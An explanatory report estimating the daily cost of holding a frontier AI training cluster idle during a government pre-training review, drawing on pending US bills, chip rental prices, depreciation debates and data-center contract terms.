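# The cost of holding AI compute idle while a training run awaits government review

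## What would a government review before training hold up?

A pre-training review is a government assessment that must be finished before a company may start a training run, the weeks or months of continuous computation that produce an AI model from data. As of December 2026, no law in the United States requires one. The closest proposals concern frontier models, those at or near the highest capability yet reached. Developers train these models on clusters, which are many AI chips linked at one site to work on a single training run. The largest clusters cost billions of dollars, and the owner or tenant keeps paying while they sit idle. If the chips are already in place when the review begins, the developer enters a hold, a period in which it is ready to train but may not start.

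The usual alternative is a pre-release review, in which officials assess a finished model before the developer offers it to others. People who want the earlier check worry that in the weeks between the end of training and release, thieves may copy the model or the developer may use it internally, which a rule about release would not cover. A pre-training review can prevent a dangerous model from being built, but officials have no model to test. They have to judge it from a plan that describes the intended size, data and safety measures, and perhaps from some results from smaller models.

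### How developers count a training run

A model begins as a very long list of random numbers, called parameters. For each batch of data in the training run, the chips compute the model's predictions, measure how far off they were, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The chips have to exchange results for every batch, so they need a very fast network and usually sit close together. A developer therefore cannot easily spread one run across whatever machines are free.

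Laws and bills measure a run by the total number of arithmetic operations in it. A common rule of thumb puts that total at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments into which developers cut text. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, and in about four more operations when the chips work out the correction. Meta's Llama 3.1, a model of 2024, had 405 billion parameters in its largest version and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

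Legislators like to measure a training run by its number of operations because a developer can calculate that before the run starts, whereas nobody knows for certain what a model can do until it exists. But the number is a rough guide to danger, because training methods improve and a later model may do more with the same number of operations.

The estimates below all use a reference cluster of 100,000 chips, which its owner could rent out at $2.35 per chip-hour. At an assumed installed cost of $40,000 per chip, the cluster costs about $4 billion. If each chip peaks at about 10^15 operations per second, close to the figure for Nvidia's H100, the whole cluster peaks at about 10^20. That is also the threshold in a North Carolina General Assembly bill, which defines a "computing cluster" as machines that are networked at over 100 gigabits per second, have a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20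 operations per second, and can be used to train AI.

Real training runs operate well below the cluster's peak speed. At an assumed 40 percent of peak, the reference cluster performs 4 × 10^19 operations per second. It takes just under three days to perform 10^25 operations and about 29 days to perform 10^26. In a 90-day run, it performs about 3.1 × 10^26 operations.

A 30-day hold would add a third to the schedule of a 90-day run. The reference cluster could finish a run of 10^25 operations in about three days, so the same hold would last about ten times as long as the training itself.

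### From chip order to release

A developer that wants to train a frontier model on a cluster of this kind orders chips many months ahead and secures a building and electricity, or leases all of these from another company. The chips arrive in batches, and technicians install them, test them and replace the faulty ones. Meanwhile, researchers train small models to settle the design and forecast how a large one will perform. Once the run begins, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's current parameters. After the main run, the developer trains the model further, for instance to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests, and then tests it. The developer then releases the model as an online service or publishes its parameters (the "weights") for anyone to download.

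A government could step in at four points along this path.

If the government reviews the chip purchase, the developer has not yet committed most of the money. Holding up the purchase delays the eventual model but leaves no hardware idle, since the chips can go to another buyer in the meantime. The reviewer knows very little at this stage, because chips have many uses and an order for 100,000 of them does not determine what anyone will train on them.

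If the review takes place after the cluster is installed but before the run starts, the developer has already paid for the cluster or committed to a lease, and its staff are ready, but it is not allowed to begin the main job for which it acquired the cluster.

Officials can examine checkpoints during the run while the chips keep working. The cluster stops only if they find a problem serious enough to halt the run.

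A review of a finished model keeps the developer from selling it, which can also be expensive, but the cluster is free by then. The developer can use it to start the next run or to serve customers of an earlier model. Of the four reviews, only the one before training normally leaves an installed cluster idle.

### The law in December 2026

The federal review that exists is voluntary and comes after training. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). In its first section he credits the industry's success partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The policy that follows is mostly about computer security. The government is to work with private companies to modernize information systems and harden them against attack (Federal Register, 2026).

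The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the result as a partnership among the government, AI developers and companies that run critical infrastructure to find and repair software flaws. The order encourages, but does not require, developers to give the government and certain "trusted partners" access to a model before release. It expressly disclaims any intent to create mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or publishing models.

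According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, the order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the developer passes it to the other trusted partners; a draft in May had allowed up to 90. Several agencies, including the Treasury and the National Security Agency, had 60 days to carry out their instructions under the order, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). That put the deadline at the start of August.

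The order is less clear about which models it covers. Another law firm, Steptoe, notes that the order does not define "covered frontier models." Its lawyers expect the term to include highly capable general-purpose systems with advanced cyber abilities and to exclude routine business models. They see no immediate mandatory hurdle for companies that build models, though they point to incentives for those that take part.

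None of this leaves a cluster idle, because a developer that voluntarily submits a finished model for a 30-day review can use the same chips for its next training run from the first day.

Earlier federal policy did cover training itself, but only through reporting requirements. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the government on runs above 10^26 operations and on clusters above 10^20 operations per second, but they did not have to wait for an answer. Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's 2025 law on frontier models requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but lets them train without permission. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two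 weeks of reaching that mark or learning that it will, but does not have to wait for approval.

No US developer has yet had to hold a cluster for a mandatory pre-training review, so there are no records of what such a hold costs or how long it lasts. Any cost figure is an estimate that has to start from chip prices, rents and how agencies in other fields have behaved.

### Bills that would reach training

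The most far-reaching proposal before Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, proposed it on 3 September 2026, MeriTalk reported. They released the full bill on 23 September. It combines a permanent ban with a temporary pause.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines the superintelligence it would ban as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so, and also as any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill's pause would also cover much less capable systems. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the pause would apply to systems trained on 10^25 or more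 operations, start at once, and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company could develop or sell such systems only with a charter from the department.

The pause would hold up large training runs even though no one would be reviewing them. Its length depends on when the government is ready, and a developer can do nothing to shorten it. The compute threshold is also low for its purpose. Llama 3.1 used nearly four times that much compute in 2024, and the reference cluster would pass the threshold on the third day of a run. During the pause, a developer could still use its chips to train smaller models or serve customers, but not for the large run it bought them for.

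Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill sets no date by which the department must be ready and no deadline for deciding on an application. Press accounts of the bill don't mention such a limit either. A company with $4 billion of chips in place could not tell its lenders whether to expect a delay of two months or two years.

The rules that would apply after the pause are less clear. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes rules under which firms would submit "pre-development plans" to the department and get final approval before public deployment. Joey Cappelletti's Associated Press report, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), mentions only the approval before deployment. If a developer only has to file a plan, it can start training the same day, and the approval comes after training, when the cluster has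 moved on to other work. If the department must accept the plan first, every large run begins with a hold. The sponsors' phrase, "model review processes" for safe "development and deployment", suggests that they want some control over the earlier stage, but the new department would write the rules.

A separate part of the bill could hurt a developer far more than waiting would. It would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", and use inside the company counts as deployment. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a critical commentary in a libertarian magazine, quotes the bill's definition of the term: any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, the first of which is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate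 it. Others include the ability to hack into computers, deceive humans, help design weapons of mass destruction and modify one's own functions.

A developer can count a training run's operations in advance, but the model's traits show up only once it is finished. The developer might sit out the pause, obtain its charter, train for three months, and then find that it may not lawfully keep the model. Reason argues that this problem already exists, because the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and automate research. If a court read the bill that way, there would be little point in estimating the cost of a hold for a frontier model, because no review could end in permission to train one. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs, but Reason's objection is about the most capable models.

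Individuals who violate the rules face up to 20 years in prison, which Sanders and Casar compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies face what they call the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means the forced dissolution of a firm. According to Reason, the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones, so a developer unsure whether a planned run would violate the rules has good reason to wait even if no official has told it to.

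In September Cappelletti thought the bill unlikely to pass Congress, which Republicans then controlled. In an interview released on 11 November, which Reason cites, Casar called a smaller "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI) an important priority for the new Congress and said it might win Republican votes. Such a bill would forbid that kind of work, so it would hold up a cluster only if someone had to certify beforehand that a given run did not involve it.

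Other legislators have proposed reviewing AI systems before deployment instead of before training. U.S. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which covers systems trained on more than 10^26 operations, ten times the Sanders-Casar threshold. It would set up an evaluation program in the Department of Energy within 90 days of enactment. As introduced, the bill would bar developers from deploying a covered system unless they complied with the program, which includes handing over detailed information on training and design, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Because a developer could train first, a slow evaluation would delay its sales but leave its chips free for other work.

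In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a model bill with separate permits for hardware, training, possession of weights and deployment. Congress did not take it up. Under such a scheme, a company could hold a valid permit for its chips and still have to wait for permission to train on them.

### The environmental precedent

With no AI hold to study, people who want to know how advance review behaves often turn to the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law on 1 January 1970. It requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of a major action before they take it. This can include private projects, such as pipelines and wind farms, that need a federal permit, federal land or federal money. If the effects are likely to be significant, the agency prepares an environmental impact statement (EIS), the longest form of review,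 which describes the effects and compares alternatives. If the agency is unsure whether they will be significant, it may write a shorter environmental assessment (EA) to decide whether an EIS is needed. Routine actions often need neither. NEPA is an attractive comparison for AI policy because it requires review in advance, leaves a public record, and has produced half a century of evidence on how long such reviews take, including the effect of deadlines that Congress added in 2023. *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing* (2017), by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, drew on NEPA to propose "algorithmic impact statements" that police would have to complete before adopting predictive software.

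The comparison with NEPA is inexact in two ways. First, NEPA requires an agency to study a project's harms, but the agency may approve the project anyway once it has described them properly, whereas an AI licensing department could refuse. Second, the cost of delay differs because a company waiting for an EIS has usually not built the project under review. It has spent money on land, engineers and lawyers, but it hasn't bought the turbines. Its position is closer to that of an AI developer reviewed before buying its chips. A developer whose installed cluster is held for a year already has $4 billion of equipment in place.

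## What does a day of idle chips cost?

Another company would have paid about $5.6 million a day to rent the reference cluster's $4 billion of equipment. A second way to price an idle day is to add up the owner's costs, mainly the value the chips lose with age and the interest on the money that bought them. These come to between $2.8 million and $4.6 million a day, depending on how many years an AI chip stays useful, which is disputed.

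### The rent the owner gives up

The calculation by rent is short:

100,000 chips × 24 hours × $2.35 = $5.64 million a day

The $2.35 was the hourly price of one Nvidia H100 under a one-year contract in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. (GPU, short for graphics processing unit, is the industry's name for these chips.) SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers, sellers and cloud companies every month. It also helps AI companies find chips to rent, so it takes part in the market it measures. In October 2025 the hourly price under the same contract was $1.70, and a day's hold of the cluster would have cost $4.08 million. The firm attributes the rise of almost 40 percent partly to demand from AI agents and video generation. Memory prices had also jumped, making new servers so expensive that some operators delayed or dropped plans to add them.

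The price has probably risen a little since. The price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* ends in April 2026, when the middle half of one-year H100 contracts fell between $2.10 and $2.70 an hour, with a midpoint of $2.40. Later figures measure different kinds of prices. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a price of $2.74 for completed rentals in mid-October at "neoclouds", the cloud companies that specialize in AI chips. The median advertised rate for on-demand use, which a customer can drop at any time, was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the "implied" rental price for the H100 at $2.95 by 28 November.

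None of these is a one-year contract price. The nearest evidence on contracts is from the data firm Silicon Data. *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost, reports the firm's figures. Between May and November, the price of one-year contracts for the B200, a newer Nvidia chip, rose 22 percent, and rents for older chips such as the H100 rose less. If the H100 contract started at $2.40 and rose by less than 22 percent, it now costs between $2.40 and $2.93. Every ten cents on the hourly price adds $240,000 to the daily cost of holding the reference cluster.

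Reports from late November suggest that rents had started to fall. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic had handed chips back to SpaceX, which rents out part of its own data centers, and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) from $15.50 to about $11. But CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), a short Chinese market summary, reports that indexes from three firms showed steady rents overall, apart from a small one-time drop in on-demand prices. In one of those indexes, the B200 price had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months. So rents in early December were well above their level a year earlier, but it was uncertain whether they would stay there.

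The reference cluster is a cheap example, because its H100s date from 2022 and a developer planning a frontier model in late 2026 would want newer chips. In the same November reading, the H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, the B200 for $9.52, and the B300, its successor, for $10.85. At the B300 price, 100,000 idle chips would cost $26 million a day in lost rent. These readings are noisy (one chip's price rose almost 15 percent in a week), but the gap between generations is too large to be noise.

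Chip rent makes up nearly all the cost of a rented cluster. SemiAnalysis' *Cluster TCO Calculator* includes a sample calculation for 4,096 chips over three years, in which storage, networking, support, setup and time lost to faults add 2 to 9 percent to the rent, depending on provider type. For the reference cluster, these additions would raise the daily cost from $5.64 million to at most $6.1 million.

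### What the owner pays

Depreciation is the fall in an asset's value over time. Accountants usually book it in a straight line, dividing the purchase price by the number of years they expect to use the asset. For the reference cluster:

$4 billion ÷ (6 × 365) = $1.83 million a day over six years

$4 billion ÷ (3 × 365) = $3.65 million a day over three years

The $4 billion figure assumes $40,000 per chip, including each chip's share of its server and network. A recent purchase provides a rough check. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of company filings, reports that IREN, which builds data centers and rents out the chips inside them, bought $5.8 billion of Dell servers to fill 200 megawatts of capacity for Microsoft. That is $29 million per megawatt. The reference cluster would draw an assumed 140 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts per chip including its share of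 everything else, so its servers would cost $4.06 billion at IREN's rate. IREN's chips are newer and use more power, so the close match is partly luck, but $40,000 is clearly the right order of magnitude.

The building is a further cost. IREN's building costs $14 million to $16 million per megawatt, or about $2.1 billion for 140 megawatts. A building outlasts several generations of chips, so we assume a life of 20 years, over which it loses about $0.3 million of value a day.

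The owner also bears the cost of capital, which is the interest on borrowed money or the return its own money could have earned elsewhere. At 9 percent a year, $4 billion costs $0.99 million a day before the owner has repaid any of it. Cape Fear Advisors found that IREN pays 9 percent on $2.4 billion that it arranged for customers without investment-grade credit ratings, and a little over 7 percent on its borrowing for the Microsoft contract. Weaker borrowers pay far more. Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *The Perilous State of the AI Trade*, report that most of the debt of CoreWeave, the best-known neocloud, carries 7 percent interest, but that buyers of its plain bonds now want 15 to 16 percent.

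| Item | Basis | Reference cluster, per day |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $1.70 an hour (contract, October 2025) | $4.08 million |
| Rent | $2.35 an hour (contract, March 2026) | $5.64 million |
| Rent | $2.95 an hour (implied price, November 2026) | $7.08 million |
| Depreciation of chips | six years | $1.83 million |
| Depreciation of chips | three years | $3.65 million |
| Cost of capital | 7 percent | $0.77 million |
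| Cost of capital | 9 percent | $0.99 million |
| Cost of capital | 15 percent | $1.64 million |

Adding up the whole table would count depreciation and interest twice, because a company that rents out a cluster has to recover both from the rent, along with the cost of electricity, the building, staff and any profit. If the chips last six years and interest is 9 percent, a day's lost rent of $5.64 million consists of $1.83 million of depreciation, $0.99 million of interest, about $0.20 million of electricity and $2.62 million for everything else.

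A hold reduces only one cost, electricity. The cluster uses 140 × 24 = 3,360 megawatt-hours on a full day, which cost about $202,000 at an assumed $60 each. An owner who loses the rent but saves that amount is $5.44 million a day worse off. The real saving is smaller because idle machines still draw some power. The saving does not reduce the depreciation figure, which excludes electricity. Even at twice the assumed price, electricity would be only about 7 percent of the rent.

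The chips age and interest comes due whether or not officials are reviewing the developer's plan, so how much of this cost to attribute to the review is a separate question.

### How many years does a chip last?

Assuming the chips last three years instead of six doubles the depreciation figure. The argument over which lifespan to use began as a question about whether cloud companies overstate their profits, long before anyone proposed reviewing training runs.

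Depreciating servers over more years lowers the expense in each year. Amazon raised the assumed life of its servers from three years to four in January 2020, when ordinary processors were improving more slowly, and its competitors did the same. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all used six years by 2023. Among the neoclouds, CoreWeave also uses six years, Lambda five and Nebius four. Amazon went back to five years for some of its equipment at the start of 2025, citing the pace of AI development. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders in 2026 that its chips and servers last five to six years. The reference cluster loses $2.19 million a day if it is depreciated over five years, and $2.74 million a day over four.

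The critics argue that a chip reaches the end of its economic life when its earnings no longer cover the cost of owning and running it, even if it still works. New chips shorten that life because they do far more work with the same electricity. Chris Brightman of the investment firm Research Affiliates estimates a chip's economic life at about three years. Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, reports Brightman's figures for the H100, which show a profit of $36,000 in its second year (a return of 137 percent) and a loss of more than $4,400 in its fourth (a return of minus 34 percent).

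Market prices provide a rough test of those figures. If the return is the year's profit divided by the year's costs, an H100 in its fourth year costs about $12,900 and brings in about $8,500, or roughly $1 for every hour of the year. The earliest H100s reached their fourth year around the start of 2026, and by March the market was paying more than twice that hourly rate.

*AI Chip Lifespans*, a note by Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, makes the critics' case more carefully. It answers Nvidia's argument that old training chips can be reused a second and third time by buyers who need less computing power. Kshirsagar argued that this would justify a life of five or six years only if there were enough such buyers, they absorbed old chips as fast as new ones arrived, and rents showed strong demand. Kshirsagar thought none of these conditions held. Nvidia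 was selling more than $115 billion of data center equipment a year, a new generation came out every 12 to 18 months, and most businesses rented AI services instead of running chips themselves. A company that wants used H100s also needs a building with power and cooling, and most companies that have one are trying to get rid of old chips themselves.

Resale prices would be the most direct evidence, because the price of a used chip reflects everything the buyer still expects to earn from it. The Princeton note on the secondary market quotes no resale prices and uses rents to gauge demand. In December 2025 an H100 rented for about $2.10 an hour, down from a peak above $8, and the older A100 rented for $1.35. Kshirsagar concluded that customers were paying for little more than the running costs and getting the hardware almost free, which seems too strong. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the electricity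 for an H100 costs about eight cents an hour. The building, staff and repairs would have to add about $2 an hour before a rent of $2.10 left nothing for the chip.

In October 2025, an owner who wanted to recover the cost of the reference cluster in three years needed $4.84 million a day: $3.65 million for the chips, $0.99 million for interest and $0.20 million for power. The cluster would have rented for only $4.08 million a day, so the critics were right that the investment lost money if the chips lasted three years. By March 2026, rents had risen enough to cover the same costs with $0.8 million a day left over, though that still had to pay for the building and staff. At the November reading of $2.95, the rent would just cover the costs if the chips lasted two years.

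High rent in one year may only mean that the owner recovers the chip's cost sooner, not that the chip will last six years. Evidence about lifespan has to come from what customers will pay for old chips, and contract renewals are the best guide to that. SemiAnalysis reported that customers were renewing H100 contracts at the rates they agreed two or three years earlier, and that some renewals ran to 2028, when the first of those chips will be about five years old. As Cape Fear Advisors noted, CoreWeave told investors that a customer had signed up for A100s, a 2020 model, for another three years at a price typical of one-year contracts. These contracts are hard to reconcile with an economic life of two or three years.

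The renewals also fit SiliconANGLE's account of how chips stay useful as they age. A chip spends its first two years or so training new models and the next two answering users' requests in real time. After that it does work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight. SiliconANGLE expects the big cloud companies to settle on five years. It discloses that many of the companies it covers sponsor its analysis, so its forecast deserves less weight than the contracts.

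The critics were wrong about the effect of newer chips. The H100's rent rose because there were not enough chips of any kind, although the critics' reasoning implied a sharp fall. In May 2026 SemiAnalysis estimated that Blackwell chips could produce 30 times as much output per second on leading models as the H100's generation had a year earlier.

If the shortage ends, part of the Princeton argument would be stronger again. Electricity supply limits how many chips many data centers can run, so their owners care about earnings per kilowatt. By SemiAnalysis' figures, 50 megawatts supports about 24,000 GB300s, a version of the B300 built into large racks, or 2.1 kilowatts per chip. At November's prices, a kilowatt earned about $5.20 an hour with the newer chip and about $2.10 with an H100. An owner who can get new chips but not more power therefore has good reason to replace old ones that still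 work. Chip rents also depend on customer demand. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that the price of AI output plunged during 2026 while chip rents climbed, and that growth in business spending on AI slowed sharply. If that continues, cloud companies will find it hard to keep charging such high rents.

A useful life of three years therefore looks too short for chips bought in 2022 and 2023, but five or six years is reasonable for chips bought at 2026 prices only if demand holds up.

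Even the right depreciation period gives only an average daily cost. AI chips lose value mainly because better ones appear, so leaving them idle does little to extend their useful life. A hold at the start of a cluster's life also takes up its most valuable days, when it can still train a frontier model. If the market value of the reference cluster fell by 30 percent in its first year, the loss that year would average $3.3 million a day, even if the owner recorded depreciation of only $1.83 million a day.

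### What a tenant owes during a hold

Many developers rent their clusters, so the cost of a hold depends on their contract. A customer who rents by the hour can stop paying at once, but nobody rents 100,000 linked chips that way. SemiAnalysis' price history shows that on-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026. Most rentals by value are under longer contracts. AI labs dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, where a single deal can cover 100 megawatts or more.

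Such contracts are commonly "take-or-pay", meaning the customer pays for the chips it reserves whether or not it uses them. CoreWeave's 2025 prospectus described its committed contracts this way. Commercial contracts often excuse a party from obligations that a government order prevents it from meeting, but commonly not from the obligation to pay money. During a hold, the provider can also still supply working chips, even though the customer is not allowed to use them for the purpose it planned.

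A company that rents out chips usually borrows to buy them, and its lender relies on the customer's contract for repayment. Letting the customer stop paying during a review would make the loan riskier and more expensive, so the company has its own reason to insist on payment. Microsoft's five-year contract with IREN, for example, excludes the clause in Microsoft's standard purchasing terms that lets it cancel an order without giving a reason, according to filings that Cape Fear Advisors read. Microsoft pays $9.7 million a year per megawatt, or $5.3 million a day for 200 megawatts.

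SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google are looser. They run to 2029, but after an initial period either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic pays about $5.27 per chip-hour and Google $11.46. A tenant with 100,000 chips at Anthropic's rate would owe $12.6 million for each day of a hold and $1.14 billion over the 90-day notice period. It could cap its losses at about that sum by giving notice on the first day, but it would have no cluster when permission came. It would do better to keep paying if it expected an answer within three months, but if it had no idea when the answer would come, it would have to guess whether to give notice.

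A developer could seek short contracts from the start, but they cost more. In Cape Fear Advisors' comparison, Microsoft pays under $10 million per megawatt-year for five years, IREN's recent three-year contracts bring in more than $20 million, and CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million. The deals involve different chips, dates and customers, so contract length doesn't explain the whole price difference. Still, few developers would pay that much more only to insure against a slow review.

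Customers also pay part of the bill in advance. SemiAnalysis' contract prices are for customers who prepay 25 percent, or about $515 million on a one-year contract for the reference cluster. IREN has been asking recent customers to prepay 45 to 55 percent of the cost of the chips. A tenant with the right to sublet might recover some of its rent during a hold. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes AI companies that rented out servers after committing to more than they could use.

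### The largest sites

The reference cluster is small next to the biggest sites of 2026. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI ranked SpaceX's Colossus 2 site in Memphis as the largest in operation, with an estimated 946 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is almost seven times the reference cluster's 140 megawatts.

Cape Fear Advisors has collected recent estimates of what such a site costs to build. They range from $43 million per megawatt, the low end for IREN's Microsoft project, to $57 million, Bank of America's figure for sites designed for AI. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, uses $50 million. At these rates, 946 megawatts would cost between $41 billion and $54 billion. The range is rough because some estimates count only the power that reaches the computers and others count the power of the whole facility.

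At IREN's costs, the servers for a site of this size would cost $27.4 billion. They would lose $12.5 million of value a day if depreciated over six years, or $25.1 million a day over three. The buildings would add about $1.9 million a day, and interest at 9 percent about $10.3 million, bringing the owner's costs to between $25 million and $37 million a day. Switching off every machine would save $1.4 million a day on electricity.

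What the site would earn in rent depends heavily on the length of the contract:

| Contract | Rent per megawatt-year | 946 megawatts, per day |
|---|---|---|
| IREN with Microsoft, five years | $9.7 million | $25 million |
| IREN with Nvidia, five years | $18.2–18.7 million | $47–48 million |
| IREN's recent contracts, three years | over $20 million | over $52 million |
| CoreWeave, three to six months | about $40 million | about $104 million |

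The lowest rent is almost equal to the owner's costs assuming a six-year life, which fits Cape Fear Advisors' conclusion that Microsoft's price roughly covers the cost of the build. The highest rent is a poor guide for so large a site. CoreWeave gets $40 million per megawatt-year on short contracts for whatever capacity it has free, and an owner who suddenly offered 946 megawatts for three months would push the price down. CoreWeave also does not say exactly which megawatts it counts. A more realistic range is $25 million to $52 million a day, or $750 million to $1.6 billion for a 30-day hold.

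Those sums are for a site that is completely idle. A company with nearly a gigawatt of chips rarely uses all of them for one training run, and the rest could keep serving customers while that run was on hold. If the run needed half the site, the hold would cost about half as much.

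## How much of that cost does the review cause?

A review causes only the costs that the company would have avoided if officials had let the run start at once. That excludes interest and depreciation, which the company bears either way. The company does lose the work that the chips would otherwise have done during the hold. If they can do other work in the meantime that earns 80 percent of the rent, the company loses $1.13 million a day instead of $5.64 million.

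### Sunk cost and opportunity cost

A sunk cost is money that a company has already spent or must pay no matter what happens next. The price of installed chips is sunk, and so is the rent under a take-or-pay contract. An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative use the company gives up.

A tenant with a one-year lease on the reference cluster pays $169 million in rent during a 30-day hold. It would have paid the same amount if officials had approved the run on the first day, so the rent does not measure the cost of the review.

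A hold delays a training run but does not cancel it. Suppose the run takes 90 days and the hold lasts 30. If the chips stand idle during the hold, the company has its model after 120 days. Without the hold, the chips would have finished the same run by day 90 and been free for other work for the remaining 30. The idle hold therefore loses the company 30 days of other work, and the market rent is a fair price for that time, even if the company values the training itself at far more. The company also gets its model a month later, so it may lose customers or its place against rivals. That loss is separate, and it is the same whether the chips are busy or idle during the hold.

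Whatever the chips earn during the hold reduces the loss. With rent and earnings both in dollars per chip-hour:

net daily cost = chips × 24 × (rent − earnings in the other use)

Eighty percent of $2.35 is $1.88, so the reference cluster loses

100,000 × 24 × ($2.35 − $1.88) = $1.13 million a day

| Earnings in the other use | Net cost per day | Net cost of a 30-day hold |
|---|---|---|
| None | $5.64 million | $169 million |
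| 50 percent of the rent | $2.82 million | $85 million |
| 80 percent of the rent | $1.13 million | $34 million |
| 95 percent of the rent | $0.28 million | $8.5 million |

The purchase price is sunk only once the company has committed to the cluster, so a company that expects a 30-day hold before every large run can allow for it when deciding whether to buy. Uptime Institute's *How AI training choices affect infrastructure costs* (2026) notes that idle time between training jobs raises the effective cost of each run because the equipment's cost is spread over fewer runs. If the reference cluster costs its owner $2.82 million a day in depreciation over six years and interest at 9 percent, a 90-day run costs $254 million, or $338 million with an idle month before it. That figure is useful to someone planning a cluster, but adding it to the lost rent would count the idle month twice.

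### What else could the chips do?

For a developer that already has a popular model, the easiest alternative use of the chips is serving more users through inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. A cluster built for training can usually handle inference because only small groups of chips need to exchange results quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between inference and research, which includes training.

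In the spring of 2026, demand for inference was strong enough to fill very large clusters. In May Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older data center in Memphis, which had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that most of this capacity was to go to inference for Claude subscribers. Anthropic said the deal would let it raise its usage limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). A developer that is rationing its service could use a cluster held for review to serve paying customers. But demand can change within months. Parekh reported that by November Anthropic had handed some chips back to SpaceX. A company that has not yet released a model also has no users to serve with an idle cluster.

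Research could also fill the time, since it takes much more computing than final training runs do. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the cost of each final run from its number of operations, the likely efficiency of the chips and a rent of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. Final runs made up an estimated 9.6 percent of spending on computing for research and development at OpenAI, 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. The rest went on experiments, artificial training data and models that the companies never released. Z.ai and MiniMax are much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they sold shares to the public.

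The OpenAI figure is for 2024, when the company spent about $5 billion on computing for research. If final runs took the same share of research computing in 2025, when research took half of the company's computing power, they used about 5 percent of the total. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the reference cluster would have been about 6 percent of its capacity. A developer that large could move experiments from its other sites onto the held cluster and use the freed capacity to serve customers. A company with only one cluster has fewer ways to fill it.

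Some of the spending outside final runs could also need approval. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's spending counted only the run that produced the released version as final, but a large trial run in preparation for it might also exceed a legal threshold. Smaller experiments could run for weeks or months before reaching a threshold of 10^25 operations. If the developer split the reference cluster into 100 experiments of 1,000 chips each, each experiment could run for about 290 days. With ten experiments of 10,000 chips, each could run for 29 days.

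Extra experiments are probably worth less than the ones already planned, because a sensible company runs the most useful ones first. But many would be experiments it meant to run later anyway, in which case the hold changes the order of the work and wastes little.

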